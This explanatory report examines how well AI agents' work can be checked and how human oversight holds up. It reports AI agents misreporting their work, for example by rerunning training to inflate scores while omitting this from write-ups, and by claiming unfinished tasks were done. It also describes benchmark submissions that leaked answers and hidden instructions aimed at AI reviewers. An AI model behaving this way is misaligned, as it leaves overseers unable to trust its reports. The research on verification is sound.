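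But an agent can also notice a flaw and leave it out of its report. Owen and Bye found this in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment that measured how much of the gain from a training technique invented by people agents could achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15 percent. Its score would be 35 percent on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the gain with the same 3,000 processor hours.

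Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and let chance improve the score. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which could easily be mistaken for a small discovery.

The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, the agents had already found the flaw, so telling them to look harder wouldn't have helped.

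In the shadow evaluations, agents mostly responded to their own reviewers by adding caveats, and in Epoch's workplace tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. So it makes sense to have somebody else check the work. The reviewer also needs the agent's records, because nobody could have learned about Sol's reruns from its write-up.

### Errors that reviewers share

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of defects get past both ($0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$). If they miss the same defects, 20 percent still get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first didn't.

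Most pairs of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the share of defects that no available reviewer can see, and let $q$ be the chance that a reviewer misses any other defect. If those other misses are independent, $n$ reviewers together miss a share

$$s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $q = 1/9$, one reviewer misses 20 percent and two together miss about 11 percent. More reviewers can't bring the share missed below 10 percent, but they can add false alarms. If each one independently objects to 10 percent of good work, at least one of ten reviewers will object to about 65 percent of it.

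Reviewers that run on the same model are likely to share errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two separate runs of agents on a problem in economic theory that reached the same central result. Its author found this reassuring but didn't count it as two independent confirmations, because both runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the 936 agents also ran on the same few families of models and, according to Maier, had the same blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a similar experience from a protein-design competition, where a separate reviewer agent helped one team but shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed.

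In one study, having a model from a different company review code did not change whether the code passed its tests. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 12 problems that users had reported in real software projects. One model wrote a fix, the other reviewed it, and the first could then revise it. Hidden tests checked the code before and after the review. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed both times and 36 failed both times.

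The experiment was small, and the reviewer's task was hard because it had one turn and no tools. If review could fix one problem in six, an experiment with 12 independent problems would still produce no fixes about 11 percent of the time. Some reviews may also have improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure.

Shakhabov's experiment also shows that models can make the same error because of what the request leaves out. For nine of the 12 problems, the models received only the title of the user's report, and none of those runs passed. If a reviewer hasn't seen a requirement either, it can't easily point out that the work misses it. Similarly, if the clinic asks two companies' models whether its program has reduced missed appointments, both may see that the count has fallen and say yes.

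### Reading the work and running it

AI reviewers that only read the work have done badly in several tests. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) tested eight models on reviewing 100 proposed changes to open-source programs. Another model compared their comments with those human reviewers had written at the time. When the models saw mainly the changed lines and a summary, the best one found 31 percent of the issues people had raised, and the average was about 26 percent. Every model scored lower overall when it also got information about the surrounding code. Depending on the model, 19 to 42 percent of the comments described code that wasn't there or made false statements about the code.

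These results probably understate how well current AI reviewers do. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were far from the best even then, and none could run the code. Kumar also had no human reviewers to compare them with. Drawing on earlier research, he suggests that a second person might find 50 to 70 percent of the issues the first one raised. If so, much of the shortfall comes from reviewers choosing different things to comment on.

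A journal that the 936 agents founded shows how much difference it makes to examine the code. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions described the limitation. Their objections therefore did little to distinguish broken drafts from corrected ones.

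When the referees were temporarily unavailable, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and withdrew it after finding leaked answers. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

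Running the code can also sort good criticisms from bad ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into small programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An author who dealt only with the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a main conclusion.

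In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies between a paper and its code, including one that the human reviewers had missed.

### What 3,460 discrepancies mean

Economics offers a much larger test, because several leading journals require authors to publish their data and code. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) built a system that reruns an article's calculations and compares the results with the published ones. They applied it to 4,452 articles from the five top-ranked general economics journals and found discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent). Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

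No team of people has checked so many articles in this way. The large studies that Schwartz and colleagues cite covered dozens or hundreds. But not all of the 3,460 articles have wrong conclusions. Some discrepancies may be in an appendix, and some may be the system's own mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a way to check that the system has understood the original code.

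The count alone can't reveal the rate of false alarms. Suppose an article reports 100 numbers and each has an independent 1.5 percent chance of failing to match. The share of articles with at least one mismatch is then

$$1 - 0.985^{100} \approx 78\%$$

This would be the result if economists made mistakes in 1.5 percent of their numbers and the system made none, or if every article were perfect and the system misread 1.5 percent of the numbers. In the earlier paper *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, human researchers examined 110 articles and reproduced more than 85 percent of the published claims. The count is compatible with that finding, because the system may have caused some of the mismatches and because an article with a mismatch can still contain mostly sound claims.

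Smaller studies show more clearly whether the AI is at fault when a reproduction fails. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) applied an AI workflow to 92 studies, including 67 with results that researchers had already verified by hand. The workflow succeeded on 87 percent, and the failures came from incomplete data or code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to reproduce 48 social-science papers from the data and a description of the methods. The strongest agents caused fairly few of the discrepancies. More came from missing data or from papers that didn't fully explain what their authors had done.

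False alarms seem to be more common where the standard is vague. In November, a project used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in astrophysics and announced 872 "major errors". For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at a few from papers he knew. The first on the list was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the description was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it wasn't an error. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors are mistakes by the AI, although a few examples can't show how many.

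Mathematics has a clearer standard of correctness. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in areas that interested him. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if only 55 percent of such reports were right, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five were. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

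### Whether the result is worth having

Running the code can show that a number in a paper matches the data, but not whether the number means what the paper claims or whether it matters. The 936 agents were much better at checking facts than at making these judgements. Agents that recalculated main findings from saved files reproduced every one they tested. But of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of AI self-improvement, and recalculating from the saved files would have reproduced the same graph.

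The agents also produced few new ideas. The study compared 125 of their papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents'. The comparison favours people, because conferences selected the human papers partly for their originality and nobody selected the agents' papers.

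A second comparison used human preprints that hadn't been through this selection. On a ten-point scale, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher than the preprints for rigour and only 0.4 points lower for novelty. Neither rating is strong evidence, because the models saw only the text, and all 21 text-only AI judges that the study tested failed a basic check involving papers with scrambled words.

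The economics system raises a similar problem. It found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent in 963 of 1,908 articles. A computer can confirm this exactly. But the change may not matter if the estimate was close to zero or wasn't one the article relied on, and somebody has to read the article's argument to find out. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on Alexis Akira Toda's experiment with papers on economic theory. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but doesn't yet reliably replace human judgement in finding it.

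At the clinic, an AI reviewer could confirm that attendance has risen from 85 to 88 patients a day and that the program sends no messages after eight in the evening. It couldn't tell from the records whether three more patients are worth an extra 50 phone calls a day. If the manager had said beforehand how many calls an extra patient was worth, the reviewer could work that out. AI can therefore take over more of this judgement when people have done more of the framing. Without that framing, the reviewer has to guess what the clinic values, and it may make the same guess as the program's author.

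### Who checks the checker

Someone also has to decide whether to trust an AI reviewer. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, faced this problem after their project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, which would have been too expensive for people to review. They listed the kinds of error such papers can contain and measured how many known errors different AI reviewers detected. The best models found about 30 percent eighteen months earlier, roughly five in six by February 2026, and 99 percent by July.

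This is far above the 31 percent in Kumar's test. Newer models explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's reviewers looked for kinds of errors that people had already defined, while Kumar's had to raise anything an experienced programmer would think worth mentioning.

The 99 percent figure also applies only to papers with one error. The reviewers detected a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, and their stated confidence was too unreliable for a person to use in deciding when to skip the check. According to the report that Cowen quotes, the project ran an AI reviewer on its 1,000 papers and found at least one error in every paper and a severe one in 842. Many of those papers probably contain several errors, so the 99 percent figure may not apply to them.

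Developers can test an AI reviewer by planting errors, so people don't have to check its verdicts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to the experiments' files. The researchers tested it by adding seven to some numbers and counting how often the program accepted them. A clinic could likewise relabel a few absent patients on purpose and see whether its AI reviewer noticed. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the clinic's staff may not have thought of this one before it happened.

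People can also audit a sample of the reviewer's decisions. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 changes that the clinic's program made to patients' records, objects to 50 and approves 950. The manager checks all 50 objections and finds that 40 are right. She then checks 95 of the approved changes, chosen at random, and finds two mistakes. She has looked at a tenth of the approved changes, so she estimates that the reviewer missed about 20 mistakes in total. It therefore found about

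$$\frac{40}{40 + 20} \approx 67\%$$

of the mistakes. She has made 145 checks instead of 1,000, and checking only the objections would have told her nothing about the mistakes the reviewer missed.

Her estimate is rough. She found two mistakes in 95 approved changes, but the reviewer could have missed anywhere from two or three mistakes to about 70 in total, so it may have caught anywhere from 36 to 94 percent of all the mistakes. The rarer the missed mistakes, the more approved changes she has to check. If she checked 300 and found no mistakes, she could be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the changes the reviewer approves contain one.

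Real audits have the same difficulty. For *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked the outcomes of two versions of 409 tasks based on eight machine-learning papers. In the version with tidied-up code, only six outcomes were invalid. OpenAI's Codex, acting as auditor, found five of them and raised one false alarm. It was right about 407 of the 409 outcomes, but its catch rate for invalid outcomes is estimated from only six cases. Even if these were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would run from 36 percent to nearly 100.

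*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both methods to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People reviewed all 316 mistakes the system suspected in 60 randomly chosen papers to measure how often it was right. They also planted 90 mistakes in other papers to measure how often it missed them. The reviewers were the researchers who designed the study, so outsiders might have been stricter.

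An audit's results apply only to the reviewer as it was then and the kind of work it was checking. The clinic would need a new sample if it switched to another model or if the program began making different changes. The old results could also become misleading if an agent learned what its reviewer overlooks. Some people already try to influence AI reviewers, and Torres mentions published figures that contained hidden instructions for them.

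The audit also can't reveal mistakes the person doing it would overlook. If the manager sees a record marked "cancelled" and assumes the patient called, she will approve it just as the AI reviewer did. She could check all 1,000 changes this way and conclude that the reviewer had missed nothing.

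## How people divide the work and how well they check it

The manager's audit is only as good as her ability to spot suspicious records. How much work AI can safely take over therefore depends partly on which decisions people keep for themselves and how carefully they check the agent's output.

### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. It counted decisions as planning if they concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done, and as execution if they concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning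 decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

Planning in this sense covers most of framing. It also includes setting the standard for verification, though not the checking itself.

The percentages treat every decision as equally important. Suppose the clinic's manager makes seven planning decisions, such as banning overbooking and choosing text messages over phone calls, and leaves three to the agent. Her share is 70 percent even if one of the agent's decisions was what to count as a missed appointment, which determines what her monthly report means.

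The study also doesn't show whether the agent could have made the decisions that people made. If the manager bans overbooking, the decision counts as hers even if the agent would have suggested the same thing. She might keep such decisions because she makes them better than the agent would, because she wants to, or because the tool waits for her to type something. Anthropic included only interactive sessions, in which somebody has to say what they want. It left out automated uses of Claude Code, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

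### What expertise adds

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script has to enforce.

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15 percent of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28 to 33 percent. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, by users in the same broad occupational group. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

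Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software jobs had verified successes in about 30 percent of sessions, compared with about 26 percent for people in other jobs. This fits the view that the valuable human contribution is understanding the problem.

However, the measures of expertise and success overlap. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and is also more likely to end up with passing tests in the transcript. The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a looser measure of success that required no hard evidence also showed a gap. Novices didn't reach even partial success in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the others.

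Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model, and it couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Still, it usefully suggests tracking whether the advantage of expertise shrinks as models improve. If it does, the models are probably starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

### Consequential work in ordinary chats

In August 2026, Anthropic announced the first results of outside research on its usage data. It wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The research itself supports a narrower claim. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had a model classify 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May. About 34 percent contained no task whose stakes it could assess. Of the rest, 56 percent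 were consequential or more serious, so the share of all conversations was about

$$0.66 \times 0.56 \approx 37\%$$

That is still a lot, but the standard for "consequential" isn't very high, since it includes client emails that need careful wording. The most serious category, which includes regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability, made up about 8 percent of all conversations.

"Delegating" may also be too strong a word for much of this work, since the person led and Claude assisted in 72 percent of conversations. Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18 percent. It worked largely alone in 59 percent of conversations about making slide decks, but in only 5 percent of those about personal medical guidance.

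People mostly became more careful as the stakes rose. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of conversations about trivial tasks and 13 percent of those about the most serious ones. The share who substantially reworked it rose from 46 percent for trivial tasks to 60 percent for consequential ones. It fell to 52 percent for the most serious tasks, where more people asked Claude to explain its output instead.

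In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret this last change as people scrutinising the output before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. The data fit both interpretations, because someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be looking for mistakes or may be about to sign it. The transcript also wouldn't show whether they took the contract to a lawyer afterwards.

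The classifications are also uncertain. For each measure, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations and revised the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, and the researchers couldn't read the Claude conversations to check the labels there. Their sample contained no Claude Code sessions and, according to Anthropic's appendix on the programme, no customers on its Team or Enterprise plans.

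### What people would like to hand over

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on how people wanted to divide work with AI, at a time when AI could not yet do much of it. The survey covered 100 tasks, ranging from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner. Respondents could choose to have a person do the task alone, a person lead with AI's help, AI lead with a person's help, or AI do everything. They most often chose to have a person lead with AI's help, and no task had an average preference for full automation. Of the four factors in the study (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), trust in the AI was the most closely related to willingness to delegate.

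Later surveys asked about systems that respondents could use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own occupations. On average, workers were positive about automating 46 percent of the 844 tasks. In 45 percent of occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between a person and AI.

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July of that year about 45 situations at work and at home. All the respondents had used AI, and most had a favourable view of it. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 percent of their answers and none of it in 16 percent. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. As in the 2019 survey, people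 who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how much attitudes have changed.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some control over it. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously" but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision. Others may have taken this for granted, so not mentioning it doesn't mean they would give up control. Still, the figure only weakly supports the idea that most people see keeping the final check as part of delegating.

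Some programmers see approving code as taking responsibility for it. *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a study of where developers want AI's help, quotes one who wouldn't fully delegate the final review of code because "my approval puts my name on it". That is a reason for people to keep the final approval even if an AI reviewer finds more bugs than they would.

### More to check than people can read

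People who do the final check on an agent's work have a lot to read. A typical Claude Code session has about four exchanges, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in each. Reading all of that, roughly 9,600 words, would take 40 minutes at 240 words a minute, and most people read code more slowly than that.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but half of all respondents reported a reduced workload and still found at least five of ten supervision activities very demanding. For example, many struggled to understand code they hadn't written or to keep track of changes across several files. False reports of success, which users also complain about online, add to the burden,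 and 41 percent said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

These impressions can be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. In another study they cite, programmers using Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as they typed, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Agents change what a person has to check, so the share may now be quite different.

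An agent's actions also need checking, because they can do harm that never appears in the finished code. The agent may ask for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to another service. Suppose the clinic's manager reads every line of the reminder program, but clicks "yes" without thinking when the agent asks to open patients' medical records. If the agent then copies the records somewhere else, her review of the code won't reveal it.

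In the survey, 61 percent of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of other developers, which isn't a clear difference. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it.

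Some of these approvals were probably sensible. A developer working on a database copy she can restore in a minute has little reason to study each command. The survey didn't measure how many of the approved actions did harm.

### Ironies of automation

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The clinic's manager could easily develop it. If the agent is right 95 times in 100, she can be right just as often by approving everything. Nearly every careful check confirms the agent's answer, so checking feels like a waste of time. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes her less likely to reach a different one herself, a related problem called anchoring.

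The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more lasting problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could, then relied on operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But people keep up their skills by using them, and automation had taken away most of the operators' practice. An operator who hadn't been running the plant would also know less about its current state, so she would have to work out what was happening before she could act.

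Better automation makes failures rarer, but it also makes the remaining ones harder for the operator to catch and handle. The operator gets less practice, and the failures that remain are likely to be ones the designers didn't foresee. It is also hard to pay attention for hours to a system that almost never needs it.

The clinic's experienced receptionist learned from phoning patients not to trust records marked "cancelled". If the agent handles bookings for the next three years, her successor may never make those calls, but he will still have to approve the agent's changes. In its break-even calculation, the clinic assumed that its check would always catch 80 percent of defects. If Bainbridge is right, that share could fall the longer the clinic relies on the agent.

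### Whether skills really fade

Hao-Ping Lee and co-authors surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about using generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. It may be reasonable to think less hard about a task that AI does well, though this result is often taken as a sign of harm. The workers were also judging their own thinking, which is hard to do accurately.

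Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured skill more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check AI-written code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write everything.

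This experiment shows that people can learn less when AI helps them, but Bainbridge was worried about experts losing skills they already had. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these patients before the clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths, and in 22.4 percent after they had got used to having the system for other patients. That drop of a fifth is large enough to take seriously, though the patients weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed.

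When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some shared this concern. They feared that they would lose technical skills and become less able to supervise Claude.

### Whether agents wear out their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes these problems worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

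The user of an agent must keep her own goal in mind while judging each proposed step, foreseeing its consequences and remembering the plan it belongs to. The agent produces reasoning and results faster than she can read them, and interrupts her for approval so often that she eventually stops paying attention to what she is approving. As she does less of the underlying work, she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to notice a mistake.

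Mitchell and colleagues add that her tired approvals could affect future models. Suppose she approves 90 percent of confident summaries, whether or not the work is sound, but only 60 percent of summaries that mention a problem. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, that training would reward the next model for leaving problems out, even if the developer didn't intend it. She would then find even less to object to in the summaries.

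Each step is plausible, and there is some evidence for the steps involving fatigue, overreliance and skill. The full loop is still a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that approvals from tired users made a later agent harder to supervise.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But there are signs of adaptation. Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned to ignore routine requests and step in when the work goes wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, though they can still miss one dangerous command in a session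 that otherwise looks fine.

Another objection is that agents only need to explain themselves better. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but point out that people often don't read them closely and that a fluent one can make people trust a wrong answer more.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues group their proposed remedies into six kinds. The clinic could try a version of each:

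| Kind of remedy | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | The manager writes down how many cancellations she expects before she sees the agent's figure |
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | The agent sends reminders freely but has to ask before changing a patient's record |
| Monitoring the supervisor | A colleague plants some false cancellations and counts how many she notices |
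| Training and practice | The receptionist handles bookings without the agent one day a month |
| Workload and breaks | Two people take turns, so nobody reviews records all afternoon |
| Role design | The person who approves the program gets no bonus for a lower count of missed appointments |

Friction has the most direct experimental support. When researchers made people think before accepting an AI's recommendation, for example by having them decide for themselves first, people relied less on wrong advice. Wheeler and colleagues note that this made the systems less convenient or satisfying to use, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave the friction out. The experiments involved advice on individual decisions, so they don't show whether a manager would still write careful estimates after an agent had asked her for 50 in a day.

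The case for training people to recognise risks is weaker, because developers in the survey who knew about security problems were, if anything, less careful about approving actions. Giving people something concrete to inspect may work better. Developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without checking them closely. But careful developers may be more likely both to look at the comparison and to check risky actions, so it would take an experiment to show whether the comparison itself makes a difference.

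Choosing better which actions need approval helps only if the agent asks in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person is only notified and has no control. The review recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they can repair the damage.

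Mitchell and colleagues didn't test any of their remedies. They acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can game it. If the clinic measures how long the manager spends on each record, for instance, she can leave the page open without reading it.

Planted errors are harder to game, but detecting a decline takes many of them. Suppose the manager's catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent over a year. The clinic would need about 80 planted errors at the start of the year and another 80 at the end to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. At five a week, each round would take 16 weeks, and by the second round the manager might have learned what planted errors look like.

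## Whether keeping both parts keeps people in charge of goals

Some people would want the manager to have the final say even if her checks get worse as she relies on the agent. They hold the fourth view, that people should set goals and accept results no matter how well AI could do both. That view makes sense only if framing the request and approving the result put people in charge, which isn't guaranteed.

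### Why keep a job that AI does better

One reason is legitimacy. If the clinic puts diabetic patients first, other patients will wait longer. They can demand an explanation from the people who made that choice, and perhaps get them replaced. If an agent made the same choice and nobody could overrule the agent, those patients would have no way to get the choice changed. That would be a problem even if the choice was wise.

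People may also be entitled to choose badly. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse.

In other cases there may be no better decision for AI to find. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it.

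The clinic's choice between idle doctors and untreated patients may have no right answer. If so, a more capable agent could describe the consequences of each option in more detail, but it couldn't discover which one is right. Whoever chooses would be deciding what kind of clinic it is. This is a good reason for the staff to keep that part of the framing, but it doesn't apply to decisions where one option is plainly better.

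A third reason is that people can correct mistakes, including the mistake of trusting AI too much. Suppose managers choose the wrong aim 15 percent of the time, but notice and change it after six months. The clinic then spends an average of $0.15 \times 6 = 0.9$ months per choice pursuing the wrong aim. If an agent is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but nobody can overrule it and its mistakes last five years, the average is $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ months.

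But the clinic does best, losing only 0.3 months, if the agent chooses and the managers can reverse its choice after six months. So the possibility of mistakes is a better reason for managers to keep the power to reverse decisions than to make every decision themselves. This conclusion also assumes that the managers would notice the agent's mistakes as quickly as their own.

### What meaningful control requires

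Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't guarantee that they're responsible for it, though responsibility is another common reason for keeping people involved. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager called Herbert, who rejects an applicant because an accredited AI system recommended doing so. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he can't see how it reached its recommendation. Although he made the final decision, it would be hard to blame him for the discrimination. He can't explain the discrimination either, and it doesn't reflect his values.

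Campaigners and governments faced a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the decision without controlling it. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

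The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Their example of a failure is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was only detecting snow in the background of the photographs. The clinic's relabelling program has a similar fault, because its count of missed appointments falls whether or not more patients come.

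The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. Suppose the engineers who sold the clinic its program know that it marks silent patients as cancelled, but assume the clinic will decide whether that is acceptable. The manager knows she is responsible for the program, but doesn't know about the marking. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but the condition isn't met because no one person has all of it.

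Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that even a highly autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful control, if people understood it well and restricted it to suitable operations. Most of the control would then come from framing. They also accept that people can be in control and still do wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war controls it and is to blame for what it does.

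Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for her own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

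These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Software like Herbert's would probably count as high-risk, while the clinic's reminder program probably wouldn't.

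Article 14 mostly protects people's role in verifying and accepting results, and does less to keep them in charge of framing the problem. It gives Herbert the right to reject a recommendation and some help in judging it, but it leaves the system's intended purpose to be defined by the company that develops it.

### When human approval makes things worse

Requiring a person's approval can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose an agent makes the right yes-or-no decision 95 percent of the time and the manager 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23 percent of cases:

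$$0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23$$

The agent is right in 19 of those 23 points. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the clinic's accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent. She can improve on the agent only if more than half of the decisions she changes were wrong, which requires her to know when to trust her own judgement.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their onboard collision-avoidance system had signalled them to climb. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots now defer to such systems by default in split-second emergencies, though they can override them. Much of a pilot's responsibility is therefore to make sure beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do.

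Approval can also do harm by making it seem that somebody considered the case. The applicant whom Herbert rejected might have been more likely to challenge the decision if she had known that no person had really judged her application.

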